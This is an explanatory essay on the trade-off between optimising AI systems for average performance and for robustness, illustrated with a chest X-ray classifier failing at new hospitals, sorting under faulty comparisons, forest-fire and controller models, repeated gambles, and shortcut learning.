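# Whether AI systems should be optimised only for instantaneous performance or also for robustness

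## The question and the terms it needs

Optimising an AI system means adjusting it to raise or lower one chosen quantity, called the objective. In machine learning, where a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, the objective is usually the average error on training data. A system optimised this way can score very well on similar data and still do badly when its users, equipment or surroundings change. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much of that score to give up for a system that keeps working under other conditions. Control engineers, economists and biologists have had similar disputes but use the main terms differently, so it helps to define them using a single example.

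### A classifier moves hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two neural networks to recognise findings on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both networks, unchanged, on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The images came from archives, not live patients, but the test mimics what happens when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere.

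Each network gives an image a score for every finding, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The researchers set the thresholds on NIH images. One of the networks, DenseNet-121, ranked images almost as well at Stanford as it did on NIH images. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. Over eight findings, it fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose in Hanoi. But the network's yes-or-no decisions got much worse at Stanford. It caught 42.4% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) on NIH images, but only one of 121, or 0.8%, at Stanford.

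*Instantaneous performance* is how well a system scores now, under the conditions of the test. For oedema, that is the 42.4%. *Robustness* is how little a system's performance falls under conditions it wasn't tuned for. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it as accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. A system that drops from 80% to 72% gets 0.9, while one that stays at 20% gets a perfect 1. A robustness figure therefore means little without a performance figure beside it.

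*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same task or an equivalent one. It matters most for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with software tools, because their behaviour varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, but only with the second can a user know in advance which tasks to give it. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as one component of reliability. It is clearer to separate the two here, because DenseNet-121 returns the same answer every time for the same file but is still useless for detecting oedema at Stanford.

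*Resilience* is the ability to recover or adapt after a failure. If the Stanford staff notice the missed cases, use their own images to choose a new threshold and restore detection, the resilience belongs to the network and the staff together.

### Robust of what, and to what

A claim that a model is robust must specify which aspect of its performance held up and under what change. DenseNet-121's ranking was robust to the change of hospital, but its oedema decisions at the NIH threshold were not. The pattern can also be reversed. In *NeuroPlast*, a pneumonia classifier trained on children in Guangzhou still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia in images from Qatar and Bangladesh, but it correctly cleared only 59.4% of the healthy images. Someone who reported only the first figure would call the model robust.

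Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define robustness in a sentence with blanks for the system, the property, the perturbations and the measure of invariance. Under this definition, efficiency is a kind of robustness to scarce resources. This complicates the contrast between efficient and robust systems, because choosing between them is partly a choice about which disturbance to withstand.

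For machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a version that someone could check. Take a target *T* (what should stay stable), a modifier *M* (what changes), a domain *D* (which changes count) and a tolerance α. The target is robust if

$$d\big(T,\;T_{\mathrm{do}(M=m)}\big)\le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

where *d* measures the distance between the target before and after someone sets the modifier to *m*. Let the modifier be the hospital, the domain Stanford alone, and the tolerance 0.05. DenseNet-121's oedema detection fell by 0.416 and fails. Its average AUROC fell by 0.033 and passes, though it would fail at a tolerance of 0.02.

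A useful system cannot be robust to everything. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows why with a classifier of handwritten digits. Suppose the classifier must keep its answer whenever an image changes by less than some fixed amount, and suppose a series of such small changes can turn any realistic image into any other. An image that the classifier labels 2 can then be turned into an image of a 3 without the answer changing at any step. The classifier therefore labels the 3 as a 2, and by the same reasoning it labels every realistic image as a 2. The assumption about small changes is open to doubt, and Hornischer's main theorem replaces it with other principles. It still seems right that any classifier that distinguishes between inputs has borderline cases, and that a designer can only influence where they lie.

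### Three quantities a designer can lower

A loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. Suppose two imaginary classifiers label the same 100 X-rays. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on each of 95 images and 3.0 on each of the other five, while classifier B has a loss of 0.3 on every image.

**Average loss over the training data.** This is the standard objective. For a model *h*, images *x* and correct labels *y*, it is

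$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big).$$

A: (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 3.0) / 100 = 0.245.
B: 0.300, so A wins.

**Worst loss over an uncertainty set.** The designer lists the disturbances Δ that the system should withstand, and each image then counts at its worst disturbance. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the objective as an expectation, which on a finite sample becomes

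$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(h(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

Suppose Δ contains "no change" and "darker exposure", and darkness raises the values for A's easy images to 0.8 and for all of B's images to 0.4. A's average is then (95 × 0.8 + 5 × 3.0) / 100 = 0.91 and B's is 0.40, so B does better.

The formula takes the maximum loss for each patient before averaging across patients. This guards against each patient's worst exposure, but the average can still hide terrible losses for a few patients.

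**Average of the worst few per cent.** Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, addresses those patients. Sort the losses from largest to smallest and average the top share τ. In the form that Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use for a sample,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau=\frac{1}{\lceil \tau N\rceil}\sum_{i=1}^{\lceil \tau N\rceil}L^{(i)},\qquad L^{(1)}\ge L^{(2)}\ge\dots$$

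At τ = 0.05, A: (5 × 3.0) / 5 = 3.0.
B: 0.3, so B wins by a factor of ten.

At τ = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average loss, and as τ shrinks towards zero it approaches the single largest loss. CVaR also accounts for changes in how common each case is. Löhr and colleagues note that it equals the worst average loss over every reweighting of the data in which no case becomes more than 1/τ times as common. At τ = 0.05, this covers a hospital where difficult patients are up to twenty times as common. It does not cover kinds of image that never appeared in the data, and with 100 images the estimate uses only the five largest losses.

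These objectives can conflict even when the designer knows the true probabilities. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of illness, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Reporting 20% minimises the average loss, at 0.50. Case by case, minimising CVaR means counting only the part of each loss above a threshold. Löhr and colleagues show that with a threshold of 0.5, the best report becomes about 39%. The loss if the patient is ill then falls from 1.61 to 0.93, but the average loss rises to 0.59. This trade-off between protection against the bad outcome and average accuracy would remain however much data the model had.

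### The argument for balance

The case for optimising robustness as well as performance runs as follows.

1. Optimisation discards whatever its objective does not reward.
2. Conditions in use differ from the conditions in the objective.
3. The losses that result can be large.
4. So designers must put robustness into the objective or into the design.

Spare capacity, a second sensor or a cautious threshold reduces efficiency on a normal day, so optimising only for normal days tends to remove it. The computer scientist David Ackley argues this for software, and the biologist Olivier Hamant argues it for living things. A learned model can keep useful behaviours by luck, so optimisation may not always remove them, but nothing in the objective protects them.

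In practice, the conditions in which an AI system is used usually differ from those in which it was tested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 deep-learning algorithms did worse on external data. There are exceptions. *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides* reports no significant difference between internal and external tests for two models that find stomach-cancer cells, though neither scored above 0.43 out of a maximum of 1. The harm from errors depends on the task, since a missed oedema can endanger a patient while a poor film recommendation only wastes an evening.

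The last step of the argument is its weak point. It holds only if robustness won't come about in some other way and the losses from protection are smaller than those from the failures it prevents. Most of the disagreement is about these two conditions.

### Performance first

One version of this view holds that robustness follows from performance. A model that has learned what disease looks like, and not the quirks of one hospital's machines, should be both more accurate and easier to move to another hospital, so better training on broader data would improve both. If so, optimisation does not discard robustness, at least when the objective is rich enough. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) comes closest to formal support for this view, proving that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". The result is weaker than it sounds, because generalising here means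 only that the average loss on fresh samples is close to the average loss on the training samples. As Freiesleben and Grote argue, robustness presupposes that ability and goes beyond it, to conditions in which the data have changed.

The evidence from AI agents is not encouraging for this version either. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy came with only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages robustness with consistency and predictability, so it doesn't isolate robustness, but if greater accuracy automatically made models much more robust, the score should have risen more.

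In the other version, engineers can add robustness later. They cannot list every future condition, so they should release a good system, watch it and repair what breaks. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, includes monitoring and alarms after release among the remedies in *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, although he also considers poor robustness a major reason why so few medical-imaging models reach hospitals. The X-ray case gives this version some support, because DenseNet-121 still ranked Stanford's oedema images well. A lower threshold would therefore recover many of them, but it would also cause more false alarms. Someone who holds this view can accept that optimisation discards things and that conditions differ, but still dispute the size of the losses, since a fault that someone catches in the first week does little damage.

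Repair depends on the fault being visible. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a decision, may expose fewer of a model's mistakes than hospitals often hope. When Chapagai and colleagues added a heat-map measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence, the detector's AUROC improved by no more than 0.011 at any site. Repair also doesn't help much when the first failure is irreversible.

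### Balance

Robey and colleagues give a technical version of the middle position. They argue that training on the average makes models accurate but brittle, while training on the worst case makes them robust but too conservative, because a few rare disturbances dominate the result. Their alternative lets the designer ignore a chosen fraction ρ of the disturbances around each example and protect against the rest. This position accepts all three premises and adds a fourth, that protection has drawbacks and some disturbances aren't worth protecting against. The difficulty is that almost anyone can agree with it, because "balance" excludes only the two extremes until somebody specifies a value for ρ or τ.

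### Robustness matters more

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and a former editor-in-chief of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, thinks the balance is badly wrong and that resilience deserves priority. He uses the term broadly to include robustness, reliability, fault tolerance and security. In *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (Vardi, 2020), he drew on a remark by the columnist William Galston in March 2020, as the pandemic spread: "Efficiency comes through optimal adaptation to an existing environment", whereas resilience requires the capacity to adapt when the environment changes abruptly. The reasoning is that a system can only be optimal for some set of conditions, and the more closely it fits them, the less capacity it has left to handle others.

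Vardi criticises his own field for teaching students to judge algorithms almost entirely by the time and storage they use. His example is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the number and quality of the links to them, which worked until people had a reason to manufacture links. He also cites a puzzle from the computer scientists Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou. Simulated annealing, a search by small random changes, generally finds better solutions than algorithms that imitate sexual reproduction, yet nearly all animals reproduce sexually. Their explanation is that sex favours genes that work well with many others, and a species with such genes copes better when its surroundings change. Vardi later expanded the essay in TU Wien's *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, where he recast the contrast as one between short-term and long-term optimisation. His positive example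 is the Internet. Its designers accepted duplication and decentralisation that looked wasteful, and it kept working when offices and schools moved online in 2020.

Vardi (2021) makes the fullest case for resilience in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*. He cites Texas, which had not weatherproofed its power grid as much of the country had, and where a winter storm in February 2021 killed nearly 200 people. He also cites Boeing's flight-control algorithm for the 737 Max, which relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the algorithm wrongly computed a stall and pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed. Vardi argues that markets will not supply enough resilience unaided. Drivers lose money on car insurance on average, and many would skip it if they could, so governments make it compulsory. In 2022, amid supply-chain disruption and a chip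 shortage, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had "grossly underestimated" how much the pursuit of efficiency had reduced resilience. In a talk in December 2025, Vardi (2025) extended the criticism to AI research, whose goal he describes as raising efficiency by reducing human labour.

Vardi accepts all three premises but thinks the conclusion doesn't go far enough. He argues that if the losses are large enough, and some of them permanent, years of slightly better averages don't make up for them. As an argument about priorities, this is strong where a failure kills people or brings down a shared network, but it is weaker as a general rule. Vardi picked his cases after the disasters, when the missing sensor or insulation was obvious, and he doesn't count what equal protection would have cost wherever nothing went wrong. The insurance example may even favour those of his opponents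 who take a middle position, since drivers buy limited cover at a limited price.

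## How optimising for one measure removes margins

The first premise of the argument for balance applies especially to margins, meaning capacity, redundancy or caution that goes unused in normal conditions but protects the system in abnormal ones. A system can become fragile without anyone deciding to make it so, if people keep removing whatever brings no measured benefit.

### Spare capacity and quiet months

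*Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a post on the software blog Made of Bugs, uses web servers as an example. Running a server at 100% of capacity avoids spending money on idle processors, but the server then can't absorb a burst of visitors or a new feature that needs slightly more computation per request. Servers also need idle capacity to back each other up. If two servers share the work and each must be able to take over from the other, neither can normally run above 50%. With ten servers, each can run at 90% and the other nine can still cover for one that breaks.

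Suppose an engineer buys an amount of spare capacity *s* at a price of *c* per unit per month. A surge comes in any given month with probability *p* and does damage *D(s)*, which shrinks as *s* grows, though by less with each extra unit. The expected monthly cost is

$$C(s)=cs+p\,D(s).$$

If some spare capacity is worth buying at all, the cost is lowest where

$$c=-p\,D'(s),$$

which is the point where one more unit of capacity costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents. Now suppose the engineer estimates costs from three quiet months. In those data *p* is zero, the second term vanishes, and the cheapest choice is *s* = 0. There is no mistake in the algebra. An automated optimiser would reach the same answer, and it would reach it more dependably than a busy engineer who never gets round to removing the last spare machine.

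Some idle capacity is waste. The post on Made of Bugs accepts that fixing a silly performance bug can make a program both faster and better able to cope with extra load. Many systems have plenty of such bugs left, which is one reason performance and robustness often improve together early on. As engineers remove this waste, more of the remaining spare capacity is useful when something goes wrong, and further savings have to come from that capacity.

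Optimisation can also use up another margin, the freedom to change one's assumptions. The same engineer worked on Sorbet, a program that checks data types in Ruby code. The team decided early that Sorbet would work out types locally and in a single pass, and built that assumption into its code and data structures. This made Sorbet much faster, but it also made some features of competing programs impossible or prohibitively hard to add. The engineer still thinks the decision was right.

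### Sorting cards with a faulty comparison

Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, tested what happens to efficient programs when one of their parts misbehaves. He took the task of sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards by comparing two cards at a time, and compared three methods:

- **Bubble sort** goes along the deck again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.
- **Quick sort** picks one card as a pivot, puts lower cards on one side of it and higher cards on the other, and then does the same within each side.
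- **Merge sort** splits the deck into small parts and joins them again in order, comparing the front cards of two parts at each step.

Programmers regard bubble sort as a beginner's mistake. On 52 cards, merge sort needs at most 249 comparisons, while a bubble sort without shortcuts makes at least 1,326.

Ackley then made the comparison step give a random answer on 10% of comparisons. He sorted 1,000 shuffled decks with each method and added up how far each card ended from its proper place. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a shuffled deck scores about 901 on average, and a reversed deck scores 1,352. Bubble sort made clearly the smallest errors, but Ackley published the results as a bar chart without exact figures.

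Quick sort is fast because it moves cards a long way after a single comparison and doesn't check that comparison again, but this also makes it fragile. Suppose the cards are numbered from 1 to 52 and quick sort has picked card 26 as its pivot. If one faulty comparison sends card 52 to the low side, quick sort never compares it with the high cards again. Even if every later comparison is correct, card 52 ends up 26 places from where it belongs and 26 other cards end up one place off, for a total error of 52. When bubble sort wrongly swaps two neighbours, the error is 2, and the next pass will probably undo it.

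Ackley acknowledges a fairly easy fix: when he repeated every comparison six times and used the most common answer, quick sort and merge sort became competitive with bubble sort. But six times 249 is 1,494 comparisons, slightly more than bubble sort's minimum. At this size, then, the efficient methods need fewer comparisons only if they run without this protection.

Ackley called the repair "a cheap hack" because it relies on the errors being independent. He therefore added a "sticky" fault, in which the comparison step repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90. Quick sort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650, so both left the deck closer to shuffled than to sorted. This time the versions that took the best of six answers still did worse than bubble sort, with errors over 250. Voting doesn't help much when several votes can repeat the same stale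 answer. Four votes are enough to win, and the chance that the first four are all repeats is one in 16.

The type of fault may also have favoured bubble sort. Late in the sort, most neighbours are already in order, so the right answer to one comparison is usually right for the next, and a fault that repeats the previous answer does little harm. Ackley points out that nobody designed bubble sort to be robust.

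Doing more work does not guarantee protection from errors either. *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (Elmenreich, 2009) reports a similar test of six standard sorting methods. The results generally supported a trade-off between accuracy and the number of comparisons, but how a method sorts also mattered. Selection sort, for example, finds the lowest card, puts it first, finds the next lowest, and so on. It makes 1,326 comparisons on 52 cards, as many as bubble sort's minimum, but it never returns to a position it has filled, so its extra comparisons don't correct its earlier errors.

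The experiment supports Ackley's case for less efficient programs only for small jobs, on computers that are idle most of the time and could have been checking their work. For a billion items, bubble sort would take years, while quick sort took under ten minutes on his laptop. He blames a habit he calls "CEO Software", short for correctness and efficiency only. A programmer proves that the code works on perfect hardware and then makes it fast, and nobody measures how bad the output gets when the hardware isn't perfect.

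### Firebreaks where the sparks usually fall

The objective for Ackley's sorting methods did not include protection against faults. A system can also become fragile when its designer has included a danger in the objective and optimised against it very well. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a 1999 paper by the physicist Carlson and the control theorist Doyle, examines this kind of fragility.

Their model is a forest on a square grid. Each site holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield *Y* is the share of the grid that still has living trees after an average fire. If ρ is the density of trees before the fire and ⟨*f*⟩ the average share of the grid that burns, then

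$$Y=\rho-\langle f\rangle.$$

With random planting, the yield rises with density until about 59% of sites hold trees. Around that density, connected clusters begin to span the whole grid, and one spark can burn most of the forest. Planting more trees after that lowers the yield, eventually almost to zero.

A planner can do much better. Carlson and Doyle assumed that sparks fall mostly in one corner of the grid and that the planner knows this from past fires. They then added trees one at a time, always on the site that most increased the expected yield. On a grid of 32 by 32 sites, this produced yields above 0.9. The resulting forest consists of compact blocks of trees separated by lines of empty sites that act as firebreaks. The blocks are larger where sparks are rarer, because a firebreak there takes up space and seldom stops a fire.

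Suppose a single row of 240 trees has seven firebreaks, which divide it into eight blocks, and 90% of sparks land in the left half. Expected loss is lowest with six blocks of 20 trees in the left half and two blocks of 60 in the right. The alternative is eight equal blocks of 30. The average number of trees lost per spark under each layout is as follows.

| Where sparks land | Optimised blocks | Equal blocks |
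|---|---|---|
| 90% on the left, as planned | 24 | 30 |
| Evenly along the row | 40 | 30 |
| 90% on the right | 56 | 30 |

Optimising saves six trees per spark if the forecast is right and loses 26 if the forecast is backwards. Optimising also doubles the size of the largest possible fire, from 30 trees to 60, even when the forecast is perfect. The full model shows the same pattern. Most fires are small and a few are enormous, because the planner has accepted huge fires where they are unlikely. If sparks then start falling evenly, large fires become more common than small ones.

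The optimised forest is also sensitive to flaws in its construction. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire gets through to the next block. A random forest hardly changes when someone adds a tree or moves the sparks. That makes it robust by the definition in the previous section, but in the same unhelpful way as a classifier that stays at 20% accuracy.

Carlson and Doyle don't conclude that planners should stop optimising. A planner can also design for flaws or for several sparks at once, though this lowers the yield somewhat, and the paper notes that engineers often aim below peak performance. Carlson and Doyle say the model doesn't represent any real system, including forests, although they see the same features in many. The Internet, for example, tolerates the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. These comparisons are only suggestive, but the model does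 establish that protecting against one disturbance can create a weakness to another, even if the designer makes no error given what they know.

### Optimal controllers with no safety margin

Doyle had already proved something similar about automatic controllers, the devices that keep aircraft level and chemical plants at the right temperature. A controller measures the machine, estimates its state and sends a correction. By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller under a standard set of assumptions called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian): the machine follows linear equations, the measure to minimise is an average of squared errors and squared control effort, and the random disturbances follow a bell curve.

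The calculation also assumes that the designer knows the machine's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a command. If the assumed gain is 1 and a worn part or a lighter load raises the real gain to 1.1, every correction has 10% more effect than the designer intended. The gain margin is how far the real gain *m* can move from 1 before the system becomes unstable, meaning that errors grow instead of dying out.

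When the controller can measure the machine's full state perfectly, the optimal design has a guaranteed margin, and the gain can halve or double without causing instability. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the optimal design has no guaranteed margin when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

His proof is a single example with two state variables. For the system to be stable, two conditions must hold:

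$$d+f-4+2(m-1)df>0 \quad\text{and}\quad 1+(1-m)df>0.$$

The number *f* rises as the designer penalises errors more heavily, and *d* rises as the designer assumes stronger disturbances. Both are always above 4. Rearranging the conditions gives the range in which the gain has to lie:

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}<m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With *d* = *f* = 10, the gain must stay between 0.92 and 1.01. With *d* = *f* = 100, an increase of 0.01% is too much. The margin shrinks towards zero as *d* and *f* grow, and even their smallest allowed values permit an increase of only 6.25%. This was awkward because engineers often penalised errors more heavily, or assumed stronger disturbances, thinking it would make a controller more tolerant.

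The LQG objective includes random disturbances and measurement errors, and the controller that minimises it handles both optimally. But the objective does not include uncertainty about the gain, so a controller scores no better for tolerating a wrong gain. An objective can therefore account for a lot of randomness and still leave a system unprotected against an error in the model itself.

One example is enough to disprove a guarantee, but it doesn't show that optimal controllers are usually fragile. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested making the estimator worse than optimal by designing it for noise that isn't there, which gives up a little performance to regain some margin.

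### An average that almost nobody gets

If losses carry over from one round to the next, maximising an average can remove margins even when the designer has accounted for every condition and knows its probability.

Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, describes a repeated bet on a fair coin in which heads raises the gambler's wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The average result of a round is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a typical gambler gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. The average rises because a few gamblers who get many more heads than tails become extremely rich. After 100 rounds, only about 14% of gamblers have more than they started with.

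Now let the gambler stake only a share *s* of their wealth each round and keep the rest aside. The average gain per round is 5% times *s*, so anyone who maximises the average stakes everything. Over one head and one tail, however, typical wealth changes by a factor of

$$(1+0.5s)(1-0.4s)=1+0.1s-0.2s^2.$$

This is highest at *s* = 0.25, where typical wealth grows by about 0.6% per round. It falls back to 1 at *s* = 0.5, and with any larger stake the typical gambler loses money. Starting from £100, the results after 100 rounds are:

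| Stake | Average wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £346 | £186 |
| 50% | £1,181 | £100 |
| 100% | £13,150 | £0.52 |

The three-quarters that the gambler holds back is a margin. It earns nothing in any round, and a gambler who maximised average wealth would bet all of it.

Peters applies the same reasoning to insurance. He simulates people who repeatedly face a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. Without insurance, they lose 4.75% per round on average, but typical wealth shrinks by about 14% per round. It can therefore make sense to pay more for insurance than it returns on average, as Vardi's motorists do. In the simulation, five people who insured each other whenever it raised their long-run growth ended up far richer than five who refused because insurance lowered their expected wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which Peters wrote with the physicist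 Murray Gell-Mann, concludes from such cases that a rational person should optimise performance averaged over time, not across imaginary copies of themselves.

Peters presents this as a correction to the foundations of economics, a claim that has met strong resistance. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies that he misdescribes expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. The theory weights each outcome by how much the person values it, rather than maximising average money, and it doesn't assume that averages across outcomes match averages over time. For example, someone who values each doubling of wealth equally will also stake a quarter on Peters's coin. Peters's side doesn't deny the overlap. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) sets out how maximising growth corresponds to maximising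 a suitable expected utility, so the two sides mostly disagree about why a quarter is the right stake.

Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximising the growth rate leads to a terrible choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten every round, but with a one in 10,000 chance each round of wiping out practically everything. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But the rare loss is so extreme that B has the lower average growth rate, so a strict growth maximiser picks A. Someone who valued every doubling equally would make the same absurd choice, so the example is also an objection to that utility function.

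The reply defends expected utility theory convincingly and shows that no growth formula suits every gambler. But it doesn't make a good average a sufficient reason to stake everything on Peters's coin. A designer needs to consider how many rounds there will be and whether losses carry over. A poor film recommendation doesn't make the next one worse, so the average over many recommendations is a fair summary, but a trading program that has lost its capital can't make it back on the next trade.

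### Living things as a counterexample

Olivier Hamant, a biologist at the French research institute INRAE, thinks it is a mistake to be attached to optimisation at all. *Robustness* (Hamant, 2023) argues that living things are robust because they are suboptimal. Human enzymes work best at about 40°C, but the body stays at 37°C. Plants store less than 1% of the energy in sunlight, while solar panels convert 13 to 18%, and Hamant attributes the plants' low yield to the need to cope with changing light. He lists inefficiency, slowness, randomness, redundancy and even inconsistency among the foundations of biological robustness, which he describes as "built against performance".

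He defines performance as achieving a goal with as few resources as possible. The notes to *The Optimization Trap*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, apply the idea beyond biology, to single-crop farming and to the risk of cyberattack when everyone runs the same software. They present AI mainly as a technology that serves performance, and that may weaken people's own skills.

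One objection is that an organism can only be suboptimal relative to some objective, and Hamant has chosen a narrow one. Suppose one enzyme works at a rate of 100 at 37°C and 60 at 40°C, while another works at 90 and 100. The second looks suboptimal if we measure only at 37°C. But if the body spends more than a fifth of its time at 40°C, the second enzyme does more work overall. And if a rate below 80 is fatal during a fever, the second is better even when fevers are rare. On this view, optimising for a wider range of conditions produces robustness.

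Carlson and Doyle treat organisms as products of natural selection, which optimises them for an uncertain environment. They also point out that organisms can be extremely sensitive to unfamiliar damage, such as a change in a single gene, a weakness that Hamant's examples leave out. Engineers can also widen an objective deliberately. *Tensort*, a sorting program written in response to Ackley's essay, is designed to resist faulty comparisons while keeping running times in the same class as quick sort and merge sort, without relying on anything Ackley would consider a crude hack.

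The objection seems logically right, and it defeats the strong form of Hamant's claim. Being suboptimal doesn't protect anything by itself. For example, selection sort is both slow and fragile, and a dense random forest burns down. Hamant's examples also show only that inefficiency and robustness occur together. Photosynthesis may be inefficient partly because of its chemistry or evolutionary history, in which case its low yield would not be evidence of a useful reserve.

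But the objection can be made to fit almost any case, because after the fact one can nearly always find some range of conditions for which a surviving organism is optimal. A wider objective helps a designer only if someone can say in advance which conditions to include and how much weight to give them.

### When nobody can list the conditions

A designer who knows the kind of danger but not its probabilities can still optimise for the worst case. In the row of 240 trees, equal blocks lose 30 trees wherever the spark lands, and no other arrangement of seven firebreaks has a smaller worst case. If the original forecast was right, however, equal blocks lose six more trees per spark than the layout designed for it. Worst-case training applies the same idea to learned models.

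Equal blocks still depend on a good deal of knowledge. The planner has assumed that the danger is fire, that there is one spark at a time and that the firebreaks hold. Firebreaks wouldn't stop an insect that flies from block to block. Widening the objective lets a designer account for more conditions, but there are always some they haven't considered.

The weaker form of Hamant's argument holds here, because some margins help against many disturbances rather than one particular cause. A spare server is useful if traffic jumps, if a machine breaks or if a new feature turns out to be slow, and nobody has to predict which will happen. The money that the gambler keeps aside is similar. A spare server is no help when the same bug stops every server at once, and backup AI models have the same problem. But general margins are the only protection a designer can add against trouble they can't describe.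 They are also the easiest to cut, because past data contain no examples of the trouble they protect against.

Designers needn't keep every idle resource. As the post on Made of Bugs points out, apparent waste may be a valuable reserve or just the result of bad design, and it usually takes someone who knows the system well to tell which. The cost equation for spare capacity can help even when an engineer doesn't know the probability of trouble. If a spare server costs £200 a month and would prevent an outage that costs £40,000, it pays for itself whenever the chance of such an outage is above 0.5% a month. An engineer who can't estimate that chance may still be confident that it is above 0.5%. Three months without an outage should hardly change their mind, because even if the chance were 10% a month, there would be no outage in three months 73% of the time.

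## Why high average accuracy hides failures in rare and changed conditions

A developer may learn little about how a system handles rare cases, even from a large test set. Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 X-rays into healthy and ill, and 5% of the images come from a portable scanner that it handles no better than a coin toss. If it classified all the other images correctly, its overall accuracy would still be about 97.5%.

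| Scanner | Images | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9,500 | 9,250 | 97.4% |
| Portable | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Half of the errors fall on 5% of the images, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this. Someone who tunes the classifier to raise overall accuracy can also make it less accurate on portable images without noticing. If a new version corrects 60 errors on fixed-scanner images and adds 50 on portable ones, overall accuracy rises to 95.1% while accuracy on portable images falls to 40%. A hospital that takes 40% of its X-rays with portable scanners would get only 78% accuracy from the original version, even though the classifier is no worse on either kind of image.

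Reporting accuracy separately for each scanner would expose the problem, but only if evaluators think to group the results that way and the test set contains enough of the rare images. A test of 200 X-rays would include about ten portable ones, which is too few to judge accuracy reliably, because guessing by coin toss would get at least seven of the ten right 17% of the time.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

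Training on average error rewards any feature that helps predict the label in the training data, including shortcuts, which are features that stop helping in the conditions where people will use the system. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives two well-known examples, snow in the background of wolf photographs and rulers beside malignant skin lesions.

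Suppose shading in the lungs matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients everywhere. A metal marker in the corner of the image matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients in the training data, but for only 50% elsewhere. If the errors of the two clues are independent, the marker is right in 68% of the training cases where they disagree. The best classifier for those data therefore follows the marker. It gets 95% on familiar images and 50% on new ones, while a classifier that used only the shading would get 90% on both. More data from the same source wouldn't change this.

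Networks also learn shortcuts that they don't need. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied simple tasks that a classifier could solve without any shortcut, and found two reasons why ordinary training relies on one anyway. The statistical reason is that examples that fit the shortcut outnumber the exceptions, so they dominate early training, and the classifier is slow to unlearn the shortcut. The geometric reason is that a classifier can often separate the classes by a wider gap if it uses the shortcut for most examples and fits the few exceptions individually.

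*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested DenseNet-121, the same network design that later missed oedema at Stanford. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only about 1% of the others. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

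Even the 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Mixing them raises the score because Mount Sinai images are far more likely to show pneumonia, and networks can easily identify which hospital an image came from. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861. But a doctor at Mount Sinai only compares Mount Sinai patients, so the increase from mixing doesn't help doctors, even at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

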